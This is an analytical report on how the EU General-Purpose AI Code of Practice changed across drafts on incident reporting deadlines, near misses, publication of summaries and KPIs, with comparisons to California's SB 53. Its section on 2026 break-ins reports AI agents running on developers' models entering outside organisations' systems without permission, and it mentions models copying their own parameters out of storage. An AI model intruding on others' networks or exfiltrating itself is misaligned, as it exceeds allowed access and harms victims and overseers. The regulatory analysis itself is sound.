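If a model contributes to serious harm, its provider must report this to the AI Office. The final text is much stricter about reporting than the second draft. It sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, where the second draft required only a report "without undue delay", and a provider can no longer wait until it has confirmed that its model was involved. The final text is looser than the third draft on a few points, mainly when the deadlines start to run and what a provider must report about near misses.

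### From a general duty to fixed deadlines

Stakeholders liked the first draft's commitment on serious incidents but asked the chairs to clarify what counts as one and how providers would identify and report them. In their notes to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs also acknowledged that a measure discussing near misses in the first draft did not match the commitment above it. Most of the detail appeared only from the second draft on.

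| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The harms in the Act's definition | The same, plus serious cybersecurity incidents | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| When suspicion is enough | Never; the provider must confirm it first | For harm to people, rights, property or the environment | For every kind of incident |
| How providers find incidents | Appropriate methods, focused on incidents that are easier to identify | Appropriate methods, with four examples | Two compulsory tasks; other methods to consider |
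| Contents of the report | Eight elements | Nine | Nine |
| First report | "Without undue delay" | Immediately, and within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Updates | Where appropriate | At least every four weeks | At least every four weeks |
| Final report | No separate report | Within 60 days of resolution | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Keeping records | 12 months | 36 months | Five years |
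| Near misses | Reporting encouraged | Known ones, within the report on a similar serious incident | Only as data on a pattern connected to a serious incident |

The second draft had no KPIs for incident reporting, so later drafts had none to remove. The chairs said the third draft sharpened the reporting commitments, which is accurate for incident reporting because that draft introduced the deadlines.

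After stakeholders told the chairs that 12 months was too short a time to keep records, the chairs tripled the period to 36 months in the third draft and extended it again in July. The longer period matters most for harms that take years to come to light, such as discrimination by a hiring tool that emerges only in a court case.

### How a provider learns of an incident

The second draft required signatories to use appropriate methods to look for serious incidents, but to concentrate on those "more feasible to identify". Its examples were death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The examples left out breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes.

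A provider that came across such a breach would still have had to report it, because the definition still applied, but it could have made very little effort to look for one. Such breaches are also easy to miss. A provider might see from its logs that a model had ranked thousands of job applicants, but not that the ranking was illegal.

Several stakeholders objected to the passage, and the chairs removed it from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The new measure still let providers choose their methods. Its four examples were tracing a model's outputs, for instance with watermarks; analysing logs while preserving privacy; reviewing outside sources; and making it easier for others to report incidents.

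The final text makes the last two methods compulsory. A signatory must review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users, companies that build on its model and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting an incident. The signatory only has to "consider" the remaining methods, which the final text lists under post-market monitoring. On balance, this is stricter than the third draft, because the AI Office can more easily check whether a provider has done two named things than whether its chosen methods were appropriate.

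The other change concerns what a provider must do once it suspects its model was involved in a serious incident. Under the second draft, the provider had to investigate any such suspicion and report the incident if it confirmed the suspicion. Because the provider ran the investigation, it had some control over when the duty to report began. If an attacker had deleted the evidence, the provider might never have been able to confirm its suspicion.

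Under the final text, a provider has to report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The third draft had a similar rule for harm to people, rights, property and the environment, but not for infrastructure disruptions or cybersecurity incidents, the two kinds of incident where a fast warning is most useful.

### The four deadlines

The chairs based the deadlines on Article 73 of the Act, which covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The deadlines for a first report in the final text are:

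- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model or an intruder copies the model's parameters out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

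These deadlines are set in days, whereas the Code uses business days elsewhere, so weekends presumably count. The time is counted from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A provider may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the limits under Article 73 are 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. The Code therefore follows the Act closely, and its main addition is the limit for cybersecurity breaches. But the Code allows 15 days for any breach of fundamental-rights law, however many people it affects, whereas Article 73 sets a 2-day limit for a "widespread infringement".

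Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Commitment 9 has no such rule, so a provider could retrain a model before the AI Office knows about the incident. A strict ban would be a poor fit for a model that millions of people use, because leaving a dangerous flaw in place while the provider writes a report could cause more harm. The provider must keep all the relevant information it gathers, but this helps only if it recorded how the model behaved before the fix.

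### Does a cyberattack count as a serious incident?

The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms and does not mention cyberattacks. If hackers use a model to enter a company's network, look around and leave without taking or damaging anything, they have committed a cyberattack, but it is hard to say which of the listed harms has occurred.

Measure 9.3 of the final text sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. But the Glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing reading of the same term, so a provider could argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms the Act lists.

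The AI Office would have the better argument. Measure 9.3 lists cybersecurity breaches separately and gives them their own deadline, which would have little purpose if a breach also had to cause a death or damage property. The recitals call for readings that help assess and mitigate systemic risk, and cyber offence is one of the four risks every signatory must assess. Many intrusions will meet the definition anyway, for example because the attacker obtained personal data in breach of data-protection law. The provider's reading is still plausible enough to delay a report while lawyers discuss it.

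The second draft mentioned cybersecurity in its reporting duty only to let signatories send a report they had already made under another framework, such as NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Neither later version includes this option, so a provider that has already filed a cybersecurity report must make sure that the AI Office also receives everything the Code requires.

### What became looser after March 2025

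Four changes between the third draft and the final text favour providers.

The most important change concerns the deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents. In the third draft, the five days ran from when the provider became aware "of the incident". In the final text, they run from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. An attack may be in the news for weeks before a provider connects it to its own model, so the difference could be large. The earlier wording was hardly workable because, read literally, it could have put a provider in breach before it had any reason to think that the attack concerned it. The new starting point is the same as for the other three deadlines, but it gives a provider more time to report if it is slow to check its logs.

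The final text also drops the word "immediately". The third draft required a provider to report a cybersecurity incident immediately and within five days at the latest. Under the final text, a provider that has all the facts on the first day may be tempted to wait until the fifth. This weakens the requirement only slightly, because Commitment 9 and the Act still require reporting without undue delay, and the AI Office could object to an unnecessary wait.

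The final text gives providers more time to report severe injuries. The third draft's ten-day limit covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", which would include paralysis. The final text reserves the ten-day limit for deaths, as Article 73 does, so a paralysing injury now falls under the 15-day limit for serious harm to health. But providers no longer have to distinguish grave injuries from serious ones, and the text makes clear that harm to mental health counts.

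The fourth change concerns near misses, which have a section of their own below.

Other changes between the third draft and the final text tightened the reporting rules. The third draft's deadlines applied where "an incident or malfunction" of the model led to harm. The final text refers to the model's "involvement", so a provider cannot avoid them by arguing that its model worked as intended when it helped a criminal. The third draft also let providers report several similar events together. The final text allows this only for incidents that occur within the reporting period, and providers must meet the deadlines for the first one.

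The final text also defines an incident as "resolved" once the provider has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A provider therefore cannot stop sending updates just because an attack has ended. The provider is still the first to decide whether its measures were enough.

### What the first report may leave out

The first report has to cover seven of the nine elements: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider can report patterns from post-market monitoring later, along with the root-cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed.

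This concession seems sensible, since few providers could explain within five days why a model behaved as it did. The second draft addressed the same problem by letting a provider note in its report that information was missing.

The concession goes further than necessary, however, because it also covers causes that the provider already knows. Suppose a provider discovers on the second day that a certain phrasing defeats its safeguards. The second draft would have required the provider to include this in its report. Measure 9.3 lets it leave the finding out of the first report and add it to the next one, up to four weeks later. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, and the AI Office could not warn them until it learned of the finding.

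The delay can be even longer when a provider resolves an incident quickly, because updates are due only for unresolved incidents. If the provider resolves the incident within four weeks of its first report, it doesn't have to send an update, and its next deadline is for the final report, up to 60 days after resolution. The AI Office can ask questions in the meantime, and a provider that withheld an important finding for two months would struggle to show that it had reported relevant information without undue delay. Here the general duty to report without undue delay offers more protection than the specific deadline, which is unusual in this part of the Code.

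The final text also lets the level of detail vary with the severity of the incident. This change matters much less, because all nine elements remain compulsory, as far as the provider knows the answers, and long reports on minor incidents would only take up the AI Office's time. A provider might underestimate the severity at first and give too little detail about a grave incident, but the regular updates should correct that.

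The Commission has since published a template for these reports. The law firm act legal observes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The second draft committed signatories to following any such template. Commitment 9 of the final text does not, but a signatory would gain little by inventing its own format.

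### A cyber breach involving Model B

Suppose Provider X has released Model B, the fictional model with strong cyber skills, and hackers use it to break into a logistics company on 1 March 2027. The table shows what X would have to report to the AI Office under the second draft and the final text.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | X reads about the break-in | No report due | No report due |
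| 9 March | X's logs show that the hackers used Model B to prepare the attack | X must investigate | The five days begin |
| 14 March | X is still investigating | No report due | First report due |
| 15 March | X confirms that code from Model B opened the way into the network | Report due "without undue delay" | No new deadline |
| 11 April | X is still working on a fix | Update "where appropriate" | Update due, if X sent its first report on 14 March |
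| 20 April | X completes the fix and its review of the remaining risk | No new deadline | The incident is resolved |
| 19 June | | No new deadline | Final report due, with the root cause |

Under the final text, X's first report is due a day before its duty to report would have arisen under the second draft. X would have a weak argument for moving the deadline to 20 March on the ground that it became aware of Model B's involvement only on 15 March. X already knew on 9 March that the hackers had used the model. The only open question was whether this use had led to the breach, and a reasonable suspicion that it had is enough.

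It is harder to say how long X could have waited after 15 March under the second draft. Whether a delay was "undue" depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was continuing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. X could hardly have justified waiting a week if the hackers were still in the network. If they had left, X might have defended a delay of several weeks, and the AI Office would have had no specific deadline to cite in response.

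The third draft would have been the strictest. X learned of the break-in on 4 March, so on a literal reading its report would have been due on 9 March, the day X found the evidence in its logs.

Other harms could bring the deadline forward. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted a port's control systems, X would have had to report by 11 March. A port that was running normally again the next day might not count as irreversibly disrupted, in which case the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would still apply.

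The second draft would require X to keep its records for at least 12 months. The final text would require it to keep a final report dated 19 June 2027 for at least five years, until 19 June 2032.

### Near misses

Now suppose that the logistics company's security team had stopped the hackers at the last moment. Neither the final text nor the second or third draft would require X to report this near miss to the AI Office, though the second draft encouraged signatories to report near misses.

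The later versions require information on near misses only once a serious incident has occurred. The third draft was stricter, requiring a report on a serious incident to list "any known near-misses" in which a similar incident had come close to happening. For example, a company that knew of a failed attack in January would have had to include it in its report on a similar break-in in March.

In the final text, near misses are one example of the data that a provider might report about a pattern. This applies only if the provider detected the pattern during post-market monitoring and has reason to connect it to the serious incident. A provider could argue that a single failed attack is not a pattern. It could leave out a near miss from internal tests before release, because post-market monitoring had not yet begun. It could also report the total number of near misses instead of describing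 each one. The duty is therefore weaker than in the third draft, but still stronger than the second draft's encouragement, which a signatory could have ignored.

The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* criticized provisions that go beyond the Act and use limited risk-management resources without clear added value. Near-miss reporting is open to both objections. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents but does not mention near misses. The Code's definition of a near miss is also so broad that it covers every refusal by a model to help with a bomb, because a serious incident could in theory have occurred and did not. A provider that reported all such refusals would send the AI Office a large amount of useless data.

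That is a good reason to define near misses more narrowly, but not to leave them out. Serious incidents should be rare, so a regulator that hears only about those will learn slowly. A failed attack can expose the same weakness as a successful one before anyone suffers. And only the AI Office can compare reports from several companies. Three providers might each dismiss an odd event that would look alarming alongside the other two. If near misses covered only cases where every safeguard failed and luck or an outsider prevented the harm, providers would file far fewer reports than the current definition suggests.

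The final text does require providers to act on near misses internally. A provider must consider them when looking for further systemic risks, and must reassess its Framework if near misses involving its own models or similar ones make it likely that a model's risks are unacceptable. If the reassessment leads to a new version of the Framework, the AI Office receives it with a changelog explaining why it changed, so the office may learn of a near miss indirectly, perhaps months later.

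### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI developers' own agents entered outside organisations' systems. In July, for example, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such a break-in fits the wording of Measure 9.3 well. Entering someone else's network without permission is a cyberattack, whether or not the developer intended it, and a model that directs the agents is involved in the attack.

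A developer could argue against reporting on the ground that the intrusion caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, which is the argument about cyberattacks discussed above. It could also argue that the breach was not "serious", a word the Code does not define for cybersecurity. This second argument might succeed if an agent had opened a single badly protected test page, but it would be unlikely to succeed if many agents had worked their way through a company's internal systems.

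An experimental version of a model already on sale in the EU is covered even while it is still in testing. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, and the Glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model. The developer would have a stronger case for not reporting if the agents ran on a separate model that it never intended to sell in the EU, since the Act's duties are aimed at models on the EU market.

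The five days would run from when the developer became aware that its model was involved, not from when the break-in happened or when the victim noticed it. If a victim announced an attack on the 10th and the developer traced it to its own agents on the 14th, the first report would be due by the 19th. It is harder for a developer to claim ignorance when its own staff launched the agents and hold the logs. The Code sets no deadline based on when a developer should have known, but a developer that failed to monitor its agents could breach the separate duty to track incidents.

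The duty to report already applied in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could enforce it, so the timing does not exempt a July incident. If the incident was still unresolved in August, the developer had to provide further updates and would have to submit a final report after resolving it. Other signatories may also have duties, because a serious incident at one company can require a competitor with a similar model to reassess its own Framework.

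It is less clear what OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the AI Office. Commitment 9 does not require a provider to publish an incident report or confirm that it has filed one, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so a lack of published reports is not evidence that a company failed to report. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been. This is a little more informative, because the Commission should already have known the number of serious incidents if the companies had reported them all under Measure 9.3. However, it may have been asking about near misses as well, or checking reports it already had, or the companies may have decided that some of the events did not qualify as serious incidents.

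Companies have a reason to read the definition narrowly, since a full report describes how their safeguards failed. To ease this concern, the recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the rules on personal data breaches, under which notifying the authorities does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

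## What signatories must publish

The duty to inform the public weakened between the first draft and the final text. The first draft required signatories to publish their Frameworks and their reports on each model, apart from redactions. The final text requires only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Each signatory decides for itself whether publication is necessary, and in practice only the AI Office can challenge that decision. California now requires large developers to publish more than the Code does.

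### From full reports to summaries

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Always | Always | Where necessary | If and insofar as necessary |
| Framework | Published | Published | Published | Summary |
| Document on each model | Full report | Model Report or a similar document, such as a system card | Model Report or a summary | Summary |
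| Reasons for release | Any cost-benefit analysis used | Not specified for system cards | Summarised | Not required |
| Sensitive commercial information | Weighed against the benefit to society | Same | Same | Removed, with no weighing |
| Deadline | None | Only in KPIs | None | None |
| Exempt models | None | None | None | Similarly safe or safer models |

Measure 22 of the first draft covered the Framework and the Safety and Security Reports, the forerunners of the Model Reports. These reports had to include test results from before and after the provider added safeguards, any cost-benefit analysis behind a release, and enough scientific detail for an independent assessment of the methods. Providers also had to write them at decision points during development, so the measure arguably extended to models not yet available outside the company. But the measure set no deadline and required only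 "appropriate" transparency, which left room to argue about how much to reveal.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that providers had objected to publishing the reports because it was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. Commitment 21 of that draft still required each signatory to publish at least its Framework and either its Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The commitment did not specify what a system card had to contain.

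The chairs also wrote that they had eased the duty by letting providers redact sensitive commercial information. This is misleading. The system card did ease the duty, but the first draft already allowed redaction in almost the same words. Under both drafts, a provider could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second draft only added an example of such information, namely details that would make safety mitigations less effective.

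Under three proposed KPIs, providers would publish a Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and both the Model Report and a summary of it within five days of the model's release. If the fictional Provider X had released Model B on Monday 1 February 2027, the report and summary would have been due by 6 February. X could have published a Framework update confirmed on the same day as late as 1 March, because it would have had five business days to send the update to the AI Office and then 15 working days to publish it. The KPIs went further than the commitment, which accepted a system card instead of the Model Report. The proposed deadlines were not binding when the chairs dropped the KPIs in March 2025.

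More importantly, Commitment II.16 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now required publication only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The information also had to be able to improve public awareness, society's resilience or the detection of risks. Under Measure II.16.1, it was sufficient to publish the Framework and either the Model Report or a summary of the provider's methods, results, mitigations and reasons for release. Because the measure didn't make these documents compulsory, a provider could have tried to publish less.

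Measure 10.2 of the final text keeps the condition but requires less when it is met. The provider need only publish a summary of its Framework. Its summary of a Model Report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, so it can leave out its methods and its reasons for releasing the model. The provider can also remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the loss to the public. X could therefore leave out Model B's cyber score because competitors would find it useful, even if hospitals and software companies would also find it useful.

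The final text tightened the third draft's duty in two ways. It requires a summary whenever publication is necessary, and it extends the duty to updates of Model Reports, where the third draft mentioned updates only for Frameworks. Providers normally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so they may have to update the public summaries as often. Like the rest of the duty, both changes apply only when publication is necessary, and the final duty is still clearly weaker than the one in the first draft.

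### Who decides what is necessary

Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes the initial decision. If it decides against publishing, it does not have to announce this or give the public its reasons.

The AI Office is well placed to disagree with a provider about what to publish, because it receives the unredacted Framework and Model Report and can see what the provider left out. It can also ask for the records that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. A provider would struggle to argue that these exclude decisions about publication, since Measure 10.2 makes publication depend on whether it is necessary for risk assessment or mitigation.

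Forcing a provider to publish would be harder, because the Commission enforces the Act, and Article 55 does not mention publication. The AI Office would have to argue either that the provider had failed to mitigate a risk by keeping the public uninformed, or that the provider could no longer rely on a Code it was not following. Confidentiality rules would limit how much of the missing information the office could publish itself.

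The measure gives researchers, journalists and companies that use the model no right to demand a summary. They can complain to the AI Office, but they would have to explain why the summary is necessary without having seen it.

Whether a provider must publish also depends heavily on how strictly one reads "necessary". If it means that nothing else would work, a provider can nearly always find an alternative. X could point out that its own staff, the outside evaluators and the AI Office all have the test results, so risk assessment can go ahead without the public. The third draft made this argument harder because its test was whether publication would "enable" assessment and mitigation, and it listed aims that involve people outside the company. The final text drops both the verb and the list. A provider can now argue that it must publish only if it needs to do so to assess its own model, which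 will almost never be the case.

The AI Office can reply that mitigation often depends on outsiders. If Model B makes it much easier to find flaws in old software, hospitals and banks can reduce the danger by updating their systems sooner, but only if they know about it. The Code's instruction to read every measure in light of its objective supports this reply. The case for publishing biology results is weaker because ordinary organisations can do little with them, although vaccine researchers and suppliers of synthetic DNA might be able to use them. The words "insofar as" would let X publish a summary of the cyber risk and withhold the rest.

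### What the AI Office sees and the public may not

Even when a provider publishes a summary, the AI Office receives much more. The public may not see:

- the full evaluation results and the random samples of the model's inputs and outputs;
- the detailed justification for accepting the risks and releasing the model;
- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the outside evaluators' reports, or the provider's explanation of why it used no outside evaluator;
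- technical developments that could change the risks, such as a new way of improving capabilities or reasoning that humans find harder to read;
- the changelog that explains why the provider updated its Model Report.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private, since sample outputs could contain dangerous instructions and a description of a new training method could be valuable to a competitor. It is harder to justify withholding the conditions under which a release would stop being acceptable. Suppose X told only the AI Office that its case for releasing Model B assumed that nobody could remove a certain safeguard. A security researcher who removed it would not know that she had undermined that case, and might treat the flaw as minor.

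The minimum contents in Measure 10.2 also do not include whether anyone outside the company tested the model, so the public may never learn this. A one-sentence statement would reveal no trade secret and would help readers judge how far to trust the results.

### The least Provider X could publish

Assume that X wants to reveal as little as possible about Model B, which scores 58 on cyber tests against Model A's 34.

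Under the first draft, X would have had to publish its report on Model B. It could have redacted the score only by showing that disclosure would substantially increase systemic risk or do commercial damage out of proportion to the public benefit. X would also have had to disclose how it ran the tests, unless similar reasons applied. The draft set no deadline, so X could have published late.

The second draft would have let X publish a system card instead. The card had to be "similar" to a Model Report, so a paragraph praising the model would not have been enough. But X could have described the cyber results in general terms and left out its reasons for the release.

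The third draft was the first under which X could have published nothing, provided it could defend the view that publication was unnecessary. Otherwise, publishing a summary of its methods, results, mitigations and reasons would have been a safe way to comply.

X may also publish nothing under the final text if it can defend the same view. Otherwise, it could publish a one-page summary. For cyber offence, X could write that Model B is considerably better than its earlier models at finding software flaws, and that X restricts access to these abilities and monitors accounts for misuse. It would have to cover the other risks too, but could do so just as briefly. Readers would not learn the score, the number of failed safeguards or why X considered the remaining risk acceptable.

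X cannot use the exemption for similarly safe or safer models because Model B's cyber score rules it out. Measure 7.6 requires a model to qualify for every identified risk to get a comparable exemption from regular updates. Measure 10.2 does not specify this condition, but it should apply here too, since X could otherwise use Model B's unchanged biology score to avoid publishing anything about the model's cyber skills.

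If Model B had matched Model A on every risk, X would not have had to publish a summary for it. This exemption can leave the public with no document on either model, because Model A predates the final text and a provider can use such a model as a reference even if it never published anything about it. The exemption would make sense if the public already had a good description of Model A. A provider may withhold its Framework on this ground only if all its models qualify, so this part of the exemption will mostly help companies that stay behind the most advanced developers.

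### The arguments for and against publication

Publication adds less work than the providers' complaint about burden suggests, because a signatory already has to write a Model Report for the AI Office. The extra work is mainly deciding what to remove and checking the result for legal risks. The chairs noted in the third draft that publishing redacted Frameworks and Model Reports, or equivalent documents, was already common in the industry, so the new condition may have changed little at first. A duty to publish matters most when a company would prefer to stop, for instance because its latest results are embarrassing or a competitor has stopped publishing.

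The chairs justified the condition as a way to align the commitment better with the Act. The Act does not require publication, so II.16 had to rest on the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This explains why the drafters tied publication to assessing and mitigating risks, but not why they let each provider judge whether publication was necessary for those aims. The Act does not require external testing either, yet the same draft made external assessment the default. The chairs could also have made a public summary the default, with exceptions where it would do harm.

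A precise account of which attacks defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse the model, and the first draft included a question for stakeholders about what kinds of transparency might increase systemic risk. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping costly research from competitors. Both concerns justify redactions, which every version allowed, but they justify withholding the whole document only if so little would remain that readers could learn nothing from it.

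The main argument for publication is that people outside the company can use the information. A university researcher who wants to test a model can choose better experiments if she knows what its developer has already tried. She can also check whether the developer's methods were sound, which she could not do from a high-level description of the results. Companies that build on the model can decide which further safeguards they need.

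Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment published two days after the third draft, argues that openly exchanging evaluation results and data is indispensable for improving safety across the field. It criticises the third draft for discouraging providers from sharing evaluations, which the second draft had encouraged larger companies to do, and calls for a stronger commitment to public disclosure. Hugging Face has an interest in this because its platform serves small and open developers who rely on shared research, but serving them also gives it direct experience of how others use such information.

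Much of Hugging Face's criticism of transparency in the third draft concerned the Code's separate transparency chapter, not II.16. Under that chapter, companies building on a model would no longer receive certain details, for example about energy use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, objected that providers would have to disclose only "contact details". This complaint also seems to concern the transparency chapter, because II.16 doesn't mention contact details.

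Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some industry bodies also still named transparency among the third draft's "serious issues". That criticism is also too general to show that they objected to II.16 in particular, so it cannot explain why the chairs cut the duty further before July.

### What companies publish in practice

In December 2024, the chairs wrote that developers typically publish model or system cards alongside models with systemic risk. In March 2025, they described publishing redacted Frameworks and Model Reports, "or equivalent", as common practice. The first claim is narrower. A system card can be detailed, but the developer chooses what to include, whereas in a Model Report it has to answer a fixed set of questions. Even if companies keep publishing cards, the public may not get the information that the first draft would have required.

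OpenAI, a signatory, has published a summary of its Framework under the Code as part of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The summary explains how the company approaches each risk. Because a Framework describes general methods, readers also need a document on each model to see whether the company followed them.

Anthropic withheld text from its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report that would have increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit. To make the redactions more credible, it showed all the withheld text to an internal review team and to METR, the evaluation organisation, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is stricter than Measure 10.2, which does not require anyone to check what a provider removes before publication. This was a single pilot report, so it does not show that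 Anthropic does this for every model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a similar check, in which a fictional developer shares all redacted text with an independent expert or auditor. METR offers this as example wording, not as a recommendation. In the August 2025 version, based mainly on the Code, the developer promised only to publish summaries "as necessary". By November, METR had revised the template to take account of a new Californian law, and the developer promised to publish its framework and model reports no later than the release of a new model.

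### California's stricter rule

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the final Code appeared. The law requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to companies with annual revenues of at least $500 million, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

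| | Measure 10.2 of the Code | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | If and insofar as publication is necessary | For every covered framework and model |
| Framework | Summary | The framework itself |
| Deadline for the document on a model | None | By the time of deployment |
| Changes to the framework | Summary of the update, with no deadline | Within 30 days, with a justification, if the change is material |
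| Outside evaluations | Not a required topic | Included in the transparency report |
| Redactions | No explanation required | Developer describes and justifies them |
| Risks covered | All systemic risks the provider identifies | Catastrophic risks |

DLA Piper (2025) gives the deadlines and notes that the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers' transparency reports summarise the model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessment results, third-party evaluations and mitigations. X could not meet these requirements with the one-page summary that might satisfy the Code, because X would have to cover third-party evaluations and the model's intended uses.

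The most important difference is that California's law has no "where necessary" test. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report, whatever it thinks the public needs. However, DLA Piper points out that the law does not define a "material modification" of a framework, so a developer might describe an important change as minor and publish it late or not at all.

METR notes that SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework. Measure 10.2 contains no such rule. The AI Office could compare a misleading summary with the full Model Report, but the measure has no provision for what should happen if the two conflict.

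California also keeps some information from the public. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law exempts from public-records requests both incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use. The digest also shows that the bill became less demanding in the legislature. An earlier version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Under the final law, companies must describe how they approach a list of topics, and the audit requirement is gone. But California's legislators, unlike the Code's drafters, kept the duty to publish unconditional.

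Its penalties are modest, with a maximum of $1 million according to IAPP, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the group. The AI Act allows much larger fines, but only for breaches of the Act itself, and a missing summary might not count as one. A small fine for a clear breach may deter companies more than a large fine that the regulator would struggle to justify.

People in Europe can read what companies publish under California's SB 53, so the law makes up for part of what the Code lost. It may also bind companies that have not signed the Code. Meta, for example, has no duty under Measure 10.2, but SB 53 applies to it if it develops frontier models, because its revenue is far above the Californian threshold. A European signatory with revenue below that threshold would not have to publish a framework under SB 53. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so a company could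 comply without publishing anything about harmful manipulation, which the Code requires every signatory to assess.

The Californian reports could also help the AI Office in a dispute about Measure 10.2. A company that has already published its cyber results in California can hardly tell the AI Office that a summary would be too burdensome or expose its trade secrets. It could still argue that a second publication is unnecessary because the first is already online. The AI Office would then have to show what the Californian report leaves out, which may include the entire assessment of manipulation.

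## Targets, regulator reports, security, reviews and staff protection

The AI Office has to do most of the checking because the public may see no more than a summary. It depends on what companies measure, write down and send. The drafters removed the numerical targets and enlarged the Model Report. They also replaced a named security standard with a goal that each provider sets, made scheduled reviews of the Framework less frequent, and reduced the clause on whistleblowers to a list of examples.

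### What went with the targets

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of its safety measures. The chairs dropped all of them in March 2025 and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final text. techUK (2025), a British trade association for technology companies, called the removal a major change. Its effect depends on what each KPI added to the measure it was attached to.

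| KPI in the second draft | Target | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that the Model Report compares with and without mitigations | 100% | Same comparison, as a duty |
| State-of-the-art evaluations for the highest risk tier | 80% | All evaluations |
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | Evaluations must be reproducible; an actual reproduction is one way to show it |
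| Research hours spent on exploratory safety work | 10% for larger companies | Open-ended testing, with no set amount |
| Highest-tier risks monitored in at least three ways after release | 75% | Monitoring that takes 11 example methods into account |
| Outside parties given guidance on collecting evidence | 10 for larger companies | No duty to share |

Nothing was lost in the first row, because the comparison became part of the Model Report. Removing the 80% target made the duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations clearer. Measure 10.2 already committed signatories to that duty, but the target was weaker, so a company with 20 tests could have used it to defend four outdated ones.

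The changes in the next three rows did make it harder for the AI Office to compare companies' testing. If one company had reproduced 60% of its most important tests and another 10%, the office could have seen the difference at once and asked about it. Now it has to read both companies' reports and argue about whether the testing was rigorous enough.

The final text drops the duty in the last row. The second draft committed signatories to make their best practices for collecting evidence widely accessible and to strive to share their evaluation tools. A recital in the final text recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but no measure requires it. The change matters most to newer companies that have not built their own tests.

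The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. That description fits the final text better than the third draft's commitment on notifications. Commitment II.14 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commits signatories to regularly notifying the AI Office of how they implement the Code and answering its questions, in interviews if necessary. The second draft already offered interviews, and the final text doesn't mention them. The final text adds raw material, such as random samples of a model's inputs and outputs, which lets the office judge a test for itself. A KPI would have given the office a percentage that the company calculated using its own view of which tests were state of the art.

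Overall, the change is mixed. The office can see more of the evidence but has fewer figures to compare, so it needs more skilled staff to reach the same conclusion. The lost figures were rough. For example, the second draft prints one security KPI twice, the second time under a measure on disclosure, although the KPI does not track disclosure.

### What the AI Office receives about each model

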